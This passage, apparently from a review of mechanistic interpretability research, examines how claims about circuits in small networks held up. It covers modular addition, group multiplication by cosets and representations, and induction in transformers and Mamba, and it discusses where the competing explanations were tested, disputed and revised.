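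The group's statements about the Clock also vary in strength. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". Yet they report in their appendix that a few first-layer neurons in networks with learned attention contain a term in a + b, and they suggest that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a short summary of both lines of work, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues describe Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock terms in later layers and logits. On this description both architectures contain both patterns, which fits the evidence better than the claim that the Clock does not occur naturally.

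One of the 2023 measures still separates the two types of network, which is a further problem for the claim that they are nearly the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity over every combination of a, b and c instead of a sample of 100. The distance between constant and learned attention was 0.775, which they label a very strong difference in their table. For distance irrelevance it was 0.208, which they call moderate. They nevertheless conclude in the text that the two are very close under all metrics.

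The later study correctly reports that neither measure sorts every network by its type of attention, since networks with learned attention cover a wide range of values. But Zhong and colleagues had not claimed that either measure would. They had found that the choice of algorithm depends on width as well as attention, so some networks with mostly learned attention should be Pizzas. The later study included only attention rates of 0 and 1 and did not vary the width, so it does not retest where the boundary between the two algorithms lies. The two types of transformer also had different learning rates and weight decay, so it is harder to attribute the remaining difference to attention alone.

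Gradient symmetricity and the disc can both be accurate for the same network because they measure different things. The disc describes the neurons' inputs for the 3,481 pairs that occur, while a gradient describes what would happen if an embedding moved slightly away from its place on the circle. Two networks can match on all of those pairs and still respond differently to such a change, and learned attention is one way this can happen.

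The extent of the agreement also depends on what counts as equivalent. The authors compare discs with discs for the two types of attention. To include the network with joined embeddings, they argue that all four architectures use one family of shapes because a disc is a linear projection of a torus. The algebra is correct, but this is a much looser standard. A projection can remove holes, and a disc and a torus have different Betti numbers. A single point is also a projection of a torus, so the standard would include a network that mapped every pair of inputs to one point, even though such a network could not add.

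The results support the view that each network uses circles and a small set of frequencies, and that the two transformers have similar first-layer neurons. They don't support strong universality across all the architectures, because the torus and the disc are different representations and the frequencies vary between networks. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on other groups, but experiments on modular addition alone cannot test this.

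The published abstracts show little sign that peer review narrowed these claims. The preprint of the remainder-theorem paper proposed that seemingly different solutions "are unified under" a common algorithm. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, states that they "actually reflect" one, and still claims that MLPs and transformers "universally implement" it. The ICLR abstract of *On The Geometry and Topology of Representations* also keeps its preprint's claim that both types of attention implement the same algorithm. Abstracts don't show whether a reviewer asked for a narrower scope or how the authors replied. In the 2023 paper, Zhong and colleagues thank their anonymous reviewers for "valuable and fruitful discussions" but do not credit them with a particular experiment.

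Replacing a trained network's learned attention weights with their averages over all input pairs, while leaving everything else unchanged, could test the remaining disagreement more directly than another comparison of shapes. The network should still add correctly if attention contributes only a weak nonlinearity, but its accuracy should drop sharply if it depends on attention to multiply.

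## Group multiplication: two accepted explanations that conflicted

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group operation. Two teams trained the same small network on other group operations and reached conflicting explanations of how it worked. ICML accepted both papers, one in 2023 and the other in 2024. A third team later found that each explanation was partly right but incomplete.

### Permutations of three objects

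A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. One element changes nothing, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and (xy)z always equals x(yz). The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. So do the six ways of rearranging three objects in a row, where xy means "do y, then x". Order matters in this second group. If we start from ABC, swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives BCA, but the same swaps in the other order give CAB.

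A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. For example, two of the six permutations do not move the object in place 3, and they form a subgroup. Sorting all six by where they send that object gives three cosets of the subgroup, each containing two permutations. Sorting them by which object ends up in place 3 gives the subgroup's other family of cosets.

A representation assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. The sign representation uses single numbers, 1 for a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Another representation puts the three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every permutation then rotates or reflects the triangle, and a 2 × 2 matrix describes the movement. For five objects, the same idea needs five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the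 result is called the standard representation. These representations are all irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller ones.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its diagonal. For the triangle, the trace is 2 for the permutation that changes nothing, 0 for each of the three swaps and −1 for each of the two rotations. The permutation that changes nothing is therefore the one with the largest trace.

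### Multiplying matrices and taking a trace

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use this property of the trace. Writing ρ(a) for the matrix of element a, their algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity and the trace is at its largest. For permutations of three objects, the trace is 2 for the right answer and 0 or −1 for the wrong ones. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case of this method.

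Their main network combined permutations of five objects. There are 120 of these, giving 14,400 ordered pairs, and the network was trained on 40 per cent of the pairs. It had separate embeddings for the two inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and no attention. It learned the sign and standard representations. Its embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible directions, one for the sign representation and 16 for the entries of the standard representation's 4 × 4 matrix. Removing the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the neurons' output raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random (about 4.8). Removing the parts that depended on ρ(a) or ρ(b) alone made no difference.

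These results show that the neurons' output contains the matrix product the algorithm needs, but not how the neurons compute it. A single ReLU neuron can't multiply directly. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how several neurons can do it together in only one case, the sign representation, where four neurons are enough to multiply two numbers that are each 1 or −1. They expected multiplication of larger matrices to work similarly.

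### Seven groups and two architectures

They then trained this MLP design and a one-layer transformer on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination. The appendix reports the share of the variance in each network's logits that the traces explain.

| Group | Elements | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 113 | 93 to 98% | 95 to 98% |
| Addition modulo 118 | 118 | 97 to 98% | 97 to 99% |
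| Symmetries of a 59-sided polygon | 118 | 49 to 57% | 46 to 68% |
| Symmetries of a 61-sided polygon | 122 | 50 to 55% | 41 to 59% |
| Permutations of five objects | 120 | 39 to 85% | 59 to 73% |
| Permutations of six objects | 720 | 35 to 64% | 45 to 66% |
| Even permutations of five objects | 60 | 44 to 51% | 25 to 63% |

In all 56 networks, the representations a network had learned explained at least 90 per cent of its embeddings. This was a large part of the evidence for weak universality. Different networks learned different representations, which was the evidence against strong universality. On permutations of five objects, one MLP learned four representations while another learned two. On addition modulo 113, the MLPs used 10 to 15 frequencies and the transformers used three or four.

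Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn lower-dimensional representations more often, but the 50 extra networks they trained from different random seeds on permutations of five objects did not follow this rule. The researchers were puzzled that these networks learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one, standard-sign, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. They calculated that standard-sign should have performed better for the same total size of weights.

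The table also shows that the traces explained nearly all the variance in the logits for modular addition, but often only about half for the other five groups. "A Toy Model of Universality" attributed the difference to ReLU neurons multiplying matrices imprecisely, and did not count it as evidence against its proposed algorithm.

### Neurons that sort permutations into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the MLP and trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. When they plotted the inputs to individual neurons, they noticed that each input took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup.

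A three-object version shows how such a neuron can help. Suppose it has to check whether xy moves the object in place 1 to place 3. First y moves that object to some place k. Then x moves whatever is in some place m to place 3. The combined permutation makes the move only if k and m are the same place. The network can check this by giving places 1, 2 and 3 the values 2, 0 and −2. The left embedding supplies the value of m and the right embedding supplies minus the value of k, so the neuron receives these totals:

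| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| m = 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| m = 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The total is zero exactly when k and m match. The ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so an active neuron rules the move out, but an inactive one is inconclusive. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active when the total is negative. When either neuron is active, its output weights lower the scores of the candidates that make this move relative to the other candidates. Enough of these exclusions eliminate every candidate except the right answer.

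The embeddings in this example are constant on cosets, because permutations with the same m share one value, as do permutations with the same k. For five objects, 25 combinations of starting place and destination identify every permutation. The trained networks also used cosets of other subgroups, including one with 20 elements.

Stander and colleagues searched every subgroup (156 for five objects and 1,455 for six) for the one whose cosets best matched each neuron. For more than 99.2 per cent of neurons, the variances within the cosets added up to less than the neuron's overall variance, and for the vast majority they were close to zero. When the researchers removed the neurons that failed this test, accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 five-object networks, and it fell to 98 and 99 per cent in the other two.

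They also changed the networks in ways that, under the coset account, should either break them or do no harm. Swapping the left and right embeddings reduced accuracy to about 1 per cent. Reversing the signs of one embedding reduced it to zero, but reversing the signs of both left it at 100 per cent, as expected if only cancellation matters. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value kept accuracy at 100 per cent and lowered the loss. Under the coset account this should help, because one neuron can then replace two.

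### Evidence that fitted both accounts

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication was equally consistent with the network using cosets. The clearest example is the trace of abc⁻¹. For permutations of three objects, it equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one, so it is 2 if all three match, 0 if one does, and −1 if none do. A network that only counts these matches will therefore produce logits that correlate with the trace, without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this result.

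Apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence that the embeddings stored representation matrices or that the neurons multiplied them. The output weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4 per cent. For neurons tied only to closely related subgroups, the average was −0.2 per cent, even though these neurons often used the same representation. The matrix account does not explain this difference.

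Chughtai and Nanda, who co-wrote the earlier paper, did not try to prevent the challenge. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

### Points that the matrices only rearrange

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) combined the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, which ICLR accepted for its 2025 conference. They found that the values a neuron assigns to cosets come from the geometry of a representation. In the three-object example, the corners of a triangle with sides of length 4, measured along a direction parallel to one side, lie at 2, 0 and −2, the values used in the table of totals above.

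Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange a ρ-set. The triangle's corners form one, and so do the five points of the standard representation. Each neuron uses two vectors b and b′ from a ρ-set and a direction a. For inputs x and y and a candidate answer z, its weights are, up to scaling:

left input: bᵀρ(x)a

right input: −aᵀρ(y)b′

output: −bᵀρ(z)b′

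All three are combinations of entries from one representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. The two inputs also cancel whenever xy maps b′ to b, as the coset account requires. The output weight is lowest for the candidates that map b′ to b.

The neurons work together, with one for every pair (b, b′) and the same direction a for all of them, so there are nine neurons for three objects and 25 for five. In the three-object case, we can scale the output weights to −1 for candidates that carry b′ to b and 1/2 for the rest. The sum over the nine neurons then gives the right answer a score of 4 and the wrong answers scores of 1, 1, −2, −2 and −2, whatever the two inputs are.

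The trace of the triangle matrices would be 2 for the right answer, 0 for three of the wrong answers and −1 for the other two. It explains only 80 per cent of the variance in the nine neurons' scores, even though these neurons follow their formula perfectly. Some of the unexplained variance in the logits of Chughtai and colleagues' networks may therefore come from the mechanism itself, though we cannot tell how much from a three-object example.

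Wu and colleagues agreed with Chughtai and colleagues that each neuron uses one representation, and with Stander and colleagues that the embeddings are constant on cosets and cancel. But Chughtai and colleagues had left the ReLU step as a black box, and the coset account was incomplete. Many sets of values cancel in the right places, and some would make a poor network, for example because other totals are also close to zero. The coset account also doesn't determine the output weights or explain why a neuron uses only one representation. Wu and colleagues proved that an embedding that uses one representation and is constant on cosets must come from a ρ-set, and they found both properties in every network they examined.

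Their account also explains the puzzle about the two four-dimensional representations. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest ρ-set for standard-sign has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100 of the layer's 128 neurons. Across all of this group's representations, the size of the smallest ρ-set tracked how often networks trained from the 50 seeds learned each one. This is good evidence for the account because the frequencies came from another team's networks.

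Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, attribute the conflict to experimental methods that made the two studies incomparable. They can't mean the task or the network design, which Stander and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both describe as identical to the original. But the tests did differ. Chughtai and colleagues measured how well a representation explained each neuron, while Stander and colleagues measured how well cosets did, and each team then ablated the parts that its own explanation treated as important or irrelevant. A ρ-set neuron scores well on both measures, so a high score on one was not evidence against the other team's explanation.

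### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues evaluated the explanations on a common scale using compact proofs, a method that their co-author Jason Gross had developed with other researchers. A program called a verifier reads a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false. A verifier can always meet this requirement by returning 0 per cent, or by trying all 14,400 pairs and returning the exact accuracy. An explanation is useful if it lets the verifier guarantee a high accuracy in less time than trying every pair would take.

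The verifier works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer beats the best wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's imperfections could reduce that margin.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

In the three-object example, the margin is 4 − 1 = 3. If imperfections can reduce it by at most 2, the real network must be right. If the best available limit on the reduction is 5, the verifier can't guarantee the answer, though the network may still be right. The margin is the same for every pair of inputs, so one run of the idealised network is enough to find it.

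Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | – |

They give no separate figure for matrix multiplication, but report that the earlier explanations alone produced no useful guarantee.

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent across the 100 networks, but it was at least 95 per cent for 45 of them and zero for roughly half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the failed networks did not fit the ρ-set account. In some, the direction a varied between neurons, and these networks also had a higher loss and larger weights. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Excluding the networks with either fault raised the average to 91.7 per cent over the remaining 55. That figure covers only networks that fit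 the explanation, so it isn't a success rate for all 100.

The coset account's guarantee of zero is not strong evidence against it, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote the verifiers for both their own account and the coset account, and they had to assume the worst wherever the coset account left a weight unspecified. They say some of these assumptions may have been too harsh. But the result does show how much the coset account leaves unspecified.

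Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold. The results went in the same direction as before. Exchanging embeddings or reversing signs can refute an explanation, but passing these tests therefore supports it only weakly.

Chughtai and colleagues claimed that both architectures used one algorithm for all seven groups. Wu and colleagues improved on that explanation but made a narrower claim. They say they understand only about half the networks they examined, based on MLPs trained on permutations of five objects.

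### Inside the neurons of a modular addition network

Modular addition networks had a similar gap. Nanda and colleagues had described what enters and leaves the layer of neurons, and Zhong and colleagues had checked what the layer does by running it on every input. Neither team had fully explained how the neurons turn the layer's inputs into its outputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied this step in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), using transformers that had constant attention and were trained on addition modulo 59.

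In their main network, most neurons worked almost entirely with one frequency. Each neuron's input was a wave shifted by some angle φ, and its output weights formed a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The angles were spread roughly evenly round the circle. With w = 2πk/59 for frequency k, the neurons' combined output then approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

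The integral runs over all angles from −π to π. One way to estimate an integral is to add up the areas of thin rectangles under the curve, and here each neuron supplies one rectangle. The left-hand side contains half the angle the network needs and the right-hand side contains the full angle, so the sum doubles the angle, as the Pizza algorithm requires.

Yip and colleagues used this explanation to guarantee a limit on the approximation's error without running the layer on every input. Across four frequencies, the guaranteed limit was 48 to 70 per cent of the integral's average size, while the measured error was only 3 to 5 per cent. Any limit below 100 per cent counts as informative, but these are far above the measured error. Yip and colleagues write that they do not know how to calculate efficiently how much the errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel out. Their guarantee covers only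 the arithmetic of one layer, whereas Wu and colleagues' covers the accuracy of a whole network.

In 100 of the networks checked across 151 seeds, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. In 78 of those 100, the output angles closely matched twice the input angles at every important frequency, and 54 met the paper's standard for evenly spread angles. The 100 networks used 358 frequencies, and the measured errors were below 10 per cent for 295 of them. The integral explanation therefore applies to most of these networks, with varying precision.

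Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in their main network's logits and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent, even though constant attention cannot carry out the Clock's multiplication. When they split the ReLU into a linear part and an absolute value and kept only the absolute value's contribution, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent and the Clock formula 85 per cent. Doubled frequencies, like those Zhong and colleagues had found in Model A, accounted for the discrepancy. As with the trace in the permutation networks, a formula can fit the outputs well and still misdescribe the steps that produce them.

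### What a reviewer could have noticed

The published version of *A Toy Model of Universality* contained several warning signs. A reviewer could have asked why the traces explained so much less of the logits outside modular addition, or how ReLU neurons multiply 4 × 4 matrices. A plot in the appendix also shows the embeddings of permutations clustering into cosets of a 12-element subgroup. Chughtai and colleagues remarked on the clusters, but the subgroup changed from run to run and they were unsure whether the pattern meant anything. They had already trained 50 seeds on this group, so they could have measured how often such clusters appeared.

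Stander and colleagues wrote that they had "completely" reverse-engineered their networks. A reviewer could have asked them to predict the output weights, which their account did not specify, or to repeat the interventions on a network that the account did not fit. They also noticed that their neurons concentrated on single representations, and attributed this to the cosets. Reporting scores for both coset structure and concentration on a single representation for the same neurons would have shown that the two properties occur together, and that the real disagreement was about how the neurons combine them.

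A stricter shared test would have been to rebuild the hidden layer from each explanation, keeping the ReLUs, calculating every neuron's incoming and outgoing weights from the explanation alone, and running the rebuilt network on all 14,400 pairs. Chughtai and colleagues would have had to specify which matrix entries each neuron combines, and Stander and colleagues which value each coset receives. Chughtai and colleagues had come close to this test when they replaced the outputs of the relevant neurons with the entries of ρ(ab), and the loss fell by 70 per cent. But this gave the network the finished matrix product, so it did not test the multiplication that was later in dispute.

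## Associative recall in transformers and state space models

Two teams compared different network designs on the same behaviour to see whether the mechanism also differed. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small networks of several architectures to look items up in a list. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared a transformer with Mamba, a state space model, both trained on ordinary text. Arora and colleagues at first reported that Mamba did not use the transformer's mechanism, but they revised this after testing a smaller part of the network.

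### Looking up a value by its key

In associative recall, a network reads a list of keys and values, followed by one of the keys again. It has to produce the value that came after that key:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

The pairs change from one list to the next, so the network can't memorise the answers and has to find them in the text. Language models do something similar with names. If a story has mentioned "Inspector Okafor", a model that reads "Inspector" again can predict "Okafor".

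A transformer with two layers can solve the task by a mechanism called induction:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "3" now records that the token before it was C.
2. At the final C, an induction head in the second layer searches for a position with a record of C, and finds "3".
3. The induction head copies "3" to the output.

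In a two-layer transformer, the first layer joins each key to its value without information about which key will be looked up. The second layer needs this record, and transformers with only one layer failed at the task in Arora and colleagues' experiments. The first layer also needs information about the order of the tokens. When Arora and colleagues removed positional information from a two-layer transformer, its accuracy fell from 100 to 5.62 per cent.

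Two networks that both answer "3" show the same behaviour. They share an algorithm if they also use the same intermediate steps, such as joining keys to values and then searching by key. They share an implementation if the same kinds of parts carry out those steps in the same places. A network with a different algorithm might work out which value belongs to the final C only when it reaches that C, without joining keys to values beforehand. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval.

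### State space models and short convolutions

Attention lets a transformer consult any earlier token, but the cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model is cheaper because it reads the tokens in order and keeps only a state of fixed size, as the recurrent networks for sentiment did. Wang, Ge and colleagues give a simplified formula for Mamba's update:

h_i = F_a(c_i) · h_{i−1} + F_b(c_i)

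Here h_i is the state after token i, and c_i is the input at that token. F_a controls how much of the old state remains, and F_b controls what the network adds. Both depend on the input, so Mamba can store one token and ignore another. It cannot recover information about an earlier token if the state no longer contains it.

The input c_i also contains information about recent tokens, because Mamba first applies a short convolution, which takes a weighted sum over the current token and the three before it. At F in the example, the sum covers 2, C, 3 and F, so the convolution can combine C with 3 before Mamba updates the state at that position.

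### Six architectures on the same lists

In the first two versions of their preprint, Arora and colleagues compared six architectures (the third version compares seven): a transformer, Mamba, H3, Hyena, BaseConv and Based, which combines short convolutions with a more efficient form of attention. Each list had 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. They trained every architecture at five widths, from 16 to 256, tried a range of learning rates and tested the networks on 320 examples.

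Accuracy measures only behaviour, so they used a form of activation patching to investigate the algorithm. In the example, they would replace the first C with another key, so that the list no longer contained the answer to the final C. They would then restore the original activity at one position between the two layers and measure how much of the right answer's probability came back.

The position where restoring activity brings the answer back depends on the mechanism. If the first layer has joined C to 3, as in induction, restoring the activity at "3" should work. If the first layer has found the answer by direct retrieval, the information will be at the final C (the query). If the second layer does the retrieval, the information will still be at the original key.

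The table gives accuracies at width 256, except that the two-layer figure for Based is its best at any width.

| Architecture | Two layers | One layer | Position that restored the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | Failed | Value |
| Based | 99.06% | Failed | Value |
| Mamba | 91.25% | 96.25% | Query |
| Hyena | 29.69% | 31.56% | Query |

H3 also failed at the task, and its best networks gave the same patching result as Mamba and Hyena. Only one BaseConv network did well enough to analyse, and it appeared to use induction. Weaker networks of the other state space designs mixed retrieval in the first and second layers.

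The transformer and Mamba were both far more accurate than Hyena, but the patching results grouped Mamba with Hyena rather than with the transformer. Results from one-layer networks supported this grouping, since the architectures that seemed to use induction needed a second layer and the others did not.

### How the account of Mamba changed

Arora and colleagues concluded in both versions of their paper that Mamba used direct retrieval, but both versions also reported an experiment that does not fit this conclusion well. Mamba could not learn associative recall when the researchers removed its short convolution, or when they gave the convolution a window of one token, which contains no earlier token. Accuracy jumped when they widened the window to two tokens, enough to cover a key and the value next to it.

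They inferred that the short convolution associated keys with values. That sounds like the joining step of induction, yet they described direct retrieval as a mechanism without association. The ablation alone could not resolve this, because it showed that Mamba needed the convolution but not what information the convolution moved or where it put it. Hyena also has a short convolution and still failed, so this component is not sufficient for good performance.

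The second version also acknowledged that Arora and colleagues had not intervened on the parts inside each architecture's main layer, because the software that makes these layers run fast is hard to modify. They had restored activity only at the boundaries between larger blocks. This limitation turned out to matter. If Mamba joins C to 3 and then looks up C, all within its first layer, the information is already at the query by the time it reaches the boundary, which is where direct retrieval would have put it.

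The third version added the missing test, an intervention inside the short convolution. In nine trained networks, the convolution moved information about a key to the next key in the list, and in one it moved the information to the value. Arora and colleagues now conclude that Mamba performs induction through the short convolution.

The original patching results may have been accurate, but the mistake was to treat a difference in implementation as a difference in algorithm. A transformer spreads the two steps of induction over two layers, while Mamba can do both in one, and a test between layers detects only the two-layer arrangement. The success of the one-layer Mamba had seemed to confirm direct retrieval, but it is equally compatible with induction inside a single layer.

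It is unclear whether a reviewer asked for the new experiment. A reviewer could have based a specific request on the stated limitation or on *Towards Universality*, which had already traced a join of this kind in Mamba. The second version of the preprint does not cite *Towards Universality*.

### From a list to a tree

In associative recall, the value always comes immediately after its key, so a network can rely on a fixed distance between them. In ordinary language, the distance between related words varies. After "John had chicken and Mary had pork", a reader can complete "The chicken was eaten by" with "John". The answer would be the same if the sentence began "John decided to have some chicken", although "John" and "chicken" would be further apart.

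Arora and colleagues designed a second task, Associative Treecall, to include this kind of variation. They generate each text from a random grammar, a set of rules for expanding symbols into longer strings. The last symbol a rule produces is the parent of the others. At the end of the text, one symbol appears again, and the network has to output its parent.

For example, one rule might produce "a b R", and another might place that phrase inside a longer one to give "a b R c S". R is then the parent of a and b, and S is the parent of R and c. The answer for b is the next symbol, but the answer for a is two places away, so a network that always picked the next symbol would get b right and a wrong.

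The first two versions of the preprint reported the same division between architectures as before. The transformer, Based and BaseConv mainly used induction, while the other designs appeared to use direct retrieval. Mamba did surprisingly well, reaching 92.19 per cent accuracy at width 256 with 20 symbols and longer grammar rules, compared with 80.94 per cent for the transformer.

A high score could reflect memorised facts about the grammar, so Arora and colleagues also withheld 20 per cent of the possible question-and-answer pairs from training. At width 256, the transformer's accuracy was 95.62 per cent on familiar pairs and 68.12 per cent on withheld ones. Mamba also generalised to some of the withheld pairs, but less well than the transformer. The patching results were similar on familiar and withheld pairs for almost every architecture, which suggests that most of the networks used the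 same mechanism for both.

Associative Treecall tests flexible retrieval better than a list with fixed spacing does, but it may allow some shortcuts. A one-layer transformer that failed at associative recall still reached 74.69 per cent on an easy version of Associative Treecall. It had no second layer to carry out induction in the usual way, so it may have learned which parents were likely under the grammar. The researchers used a single grammar for all the networks in each experiment, which makes the comparison fair but means the networks could learn such regularities.

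The third version reports that when Arora and colleagues removed the short convolutions, Mamba learned to perform induction across two layers on this task, much as a transformer does. Mamba can therefore implement induction with the transformer's two-layer arrangement, even though networks with a short convolution learned to implement it differently. A claim that "Mamba performs induction in one layer" would need to mention the short convolution.

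### Matching features across architectures

Wang, Ge and colleagues began with a broader comparison between Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, and Mamba-130M, which has 24. Both models were trained on the same text and used the same tokenizer, so differences in the data were unlikely to explain differences between the models.

A transformer's neurons have no clear counterpart in Mamba, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. One feature might respond to the phrase "more or less", for instance. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features for each layer of both models.

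They then ran both models on the same million tokens and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For every feature in Pythia, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature with the most similar responses. They measured similarity with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two sets of responses rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.681.

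This number is hard to interpret alone, because a search through almost 590,000 Mamba features will turn up some good matches by chance. To estimate that effect, the researchers repeated the search with random features that were active as rarely as the real ones. They calculated that the average with random features would exceed 0.196 less than 1 per cent of the time.

The researchers also estimated how high the score could realistically go. Comparing two Pythia models trained from different seeds gave an average of 0.725. Retraining only the autoencoders on the same Pythia model gave 0.806, so much of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from the measurement method. Changing the model's seed lowered the average by 0.081, and changing the architecture as well lowered it by a further 0.044.

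They repeated the comparison under other conditions, some of which appear below.

| Condition | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia seeds | Same Pythia, new autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Other web text | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Twice as many features | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Another type of autoencoder | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
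| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The extra loss from changing the architecture was small in every row, between 0.02 and 0.055. However, Mamba may have had a slight advantage. It has twice as many layers as Pythia, so the search for a match covered twice as many features in Mamba as in the second Pythia model.

Simple features matched best between the models. Those with correlations near 1 typically responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Two language models trained on the same text will probably both represent punctuation, whatever their design. More complex features usually had lower correlations, even when they seemed to share a theme. This made it difficult to tell whether a feature was missing from one model or merely responded to somewhat different examples, and the researchers could not identify any feature specific to one architecture.

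The evidence about complexity is uncertain. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rated how complex the features were. When the researchers compared its scores with human ratings of 64 features, the two matched only loosely, with a linear fit explaining 29 per cent of the variance.

Results were weaker for a third architecture, RWKV, which combines ideas from recurrent networks and transformers. Pythia features had an average correlation of 0.61 with their RWKV matches, while RWKV features had an average correlation of 0.49 with their Pythia matches. *Towards Universality* does not compare two RWKV seeds, so the lower scores could come from the architecture or from poorly trained autoencoders.

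The 2024 preprint of *Towards Universality* included RWKV but not the random features, the larger models or the computer code. It reported almost no similarity between individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba. The published version qualifies this by adding a random comparison for neurons too. Their best matches averaged 0.291, compared with 0.078 by chance. The later tests make the main result more convincing.

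Matching features between two models shows that they respond to similar things in a text, but it does not directly test whether they share a behaviour, an algorithm or an implementation. For example, both models could have a feature for "Inspector" and use it differently to predict the next word.

### Off by one

To compare how the models use information, Wang, Ge and colleagues traced induction in Mamba-130M. They generated random sequences in which a token A was followed by B and appeared again later, when the model should predict B. They then worked backwards from the prediction using path patching, the method from the study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

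First, they replaced B in a second copy of the sequence. They then transferred the state of one layer at a time from that copy into the original run, just before the second A. Transferring the state of layer 17 lowered B's logit by about 8 to 10, whether the two As were 8 tokens apart or 128. Layer 20 had the next most consistent effect, a drop of at most about 2.

They then looked for where the information entered layer 17's state. Changing the state's input at B had almost no effect, but changing it at the token after B lowered B's logit by 9 to 17. Interventions before the short convolution showed that the information about A was still at A and that about B was still at B, so the convolution must have brought the two together at the token after B.

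In the list "A 2 C 3 F 9", a transformer joins C to 3 at the position of "3", whereas Mamba would join them one token later, at F. The researchers call this delay Off-by-One. Mamba's design does not require it, and they did not know why it occurs. They saw the same delay in indirect object identification, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had in their study of that task.

In Arora and colleagues' lists, the token after a value is the next key. The nine networks whose convolution moved information to the next key therefore had the same delay as the pretrained Mamba. This is good evidence that the finding applies beyond one model, because the two teams used different training data and tests. But one of Arora and colleagues' networks joined the pair at the value, so even small Mamba networks do not all have the delay.

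It is probably not necessary for success either. Mamba could learn associative recall with a convolution window of two tokens, which is too short to reach from the next key back to the original one within a single layer. Those networks may have joined each pair at the value, or used both layers to move the information further. Patching their activations would show which they did.

*Towards Universality* concludes that Mamba and transformers "implement the same induction algorithm". The path patching results support this if the algorithm means joining neighbouring tokens and later using the first to retrieve the second. The researchers traced the circuit only in Mamba and relied on earlier work for the transformer's version. They acknowledged that they had not measured how similar the two circuits are, so the conclusion is based on comparing two diagrams.

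A transformer joins each pair with an attention head and stores the result at the value's position, where later tokens can attend to it, whereas Mamba uses a convolution and has to fit every pair into a state of fixed size. If that state becomes too full, Mamba should lose pairs that a transformer can still retrieve. Lengthening the lists while keeping both networks the same width would test this, and patching at each length would show whether Mamba had failed to join a pair or had lost it afterwards.

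## Toy models of superposition: review by published comment and replication

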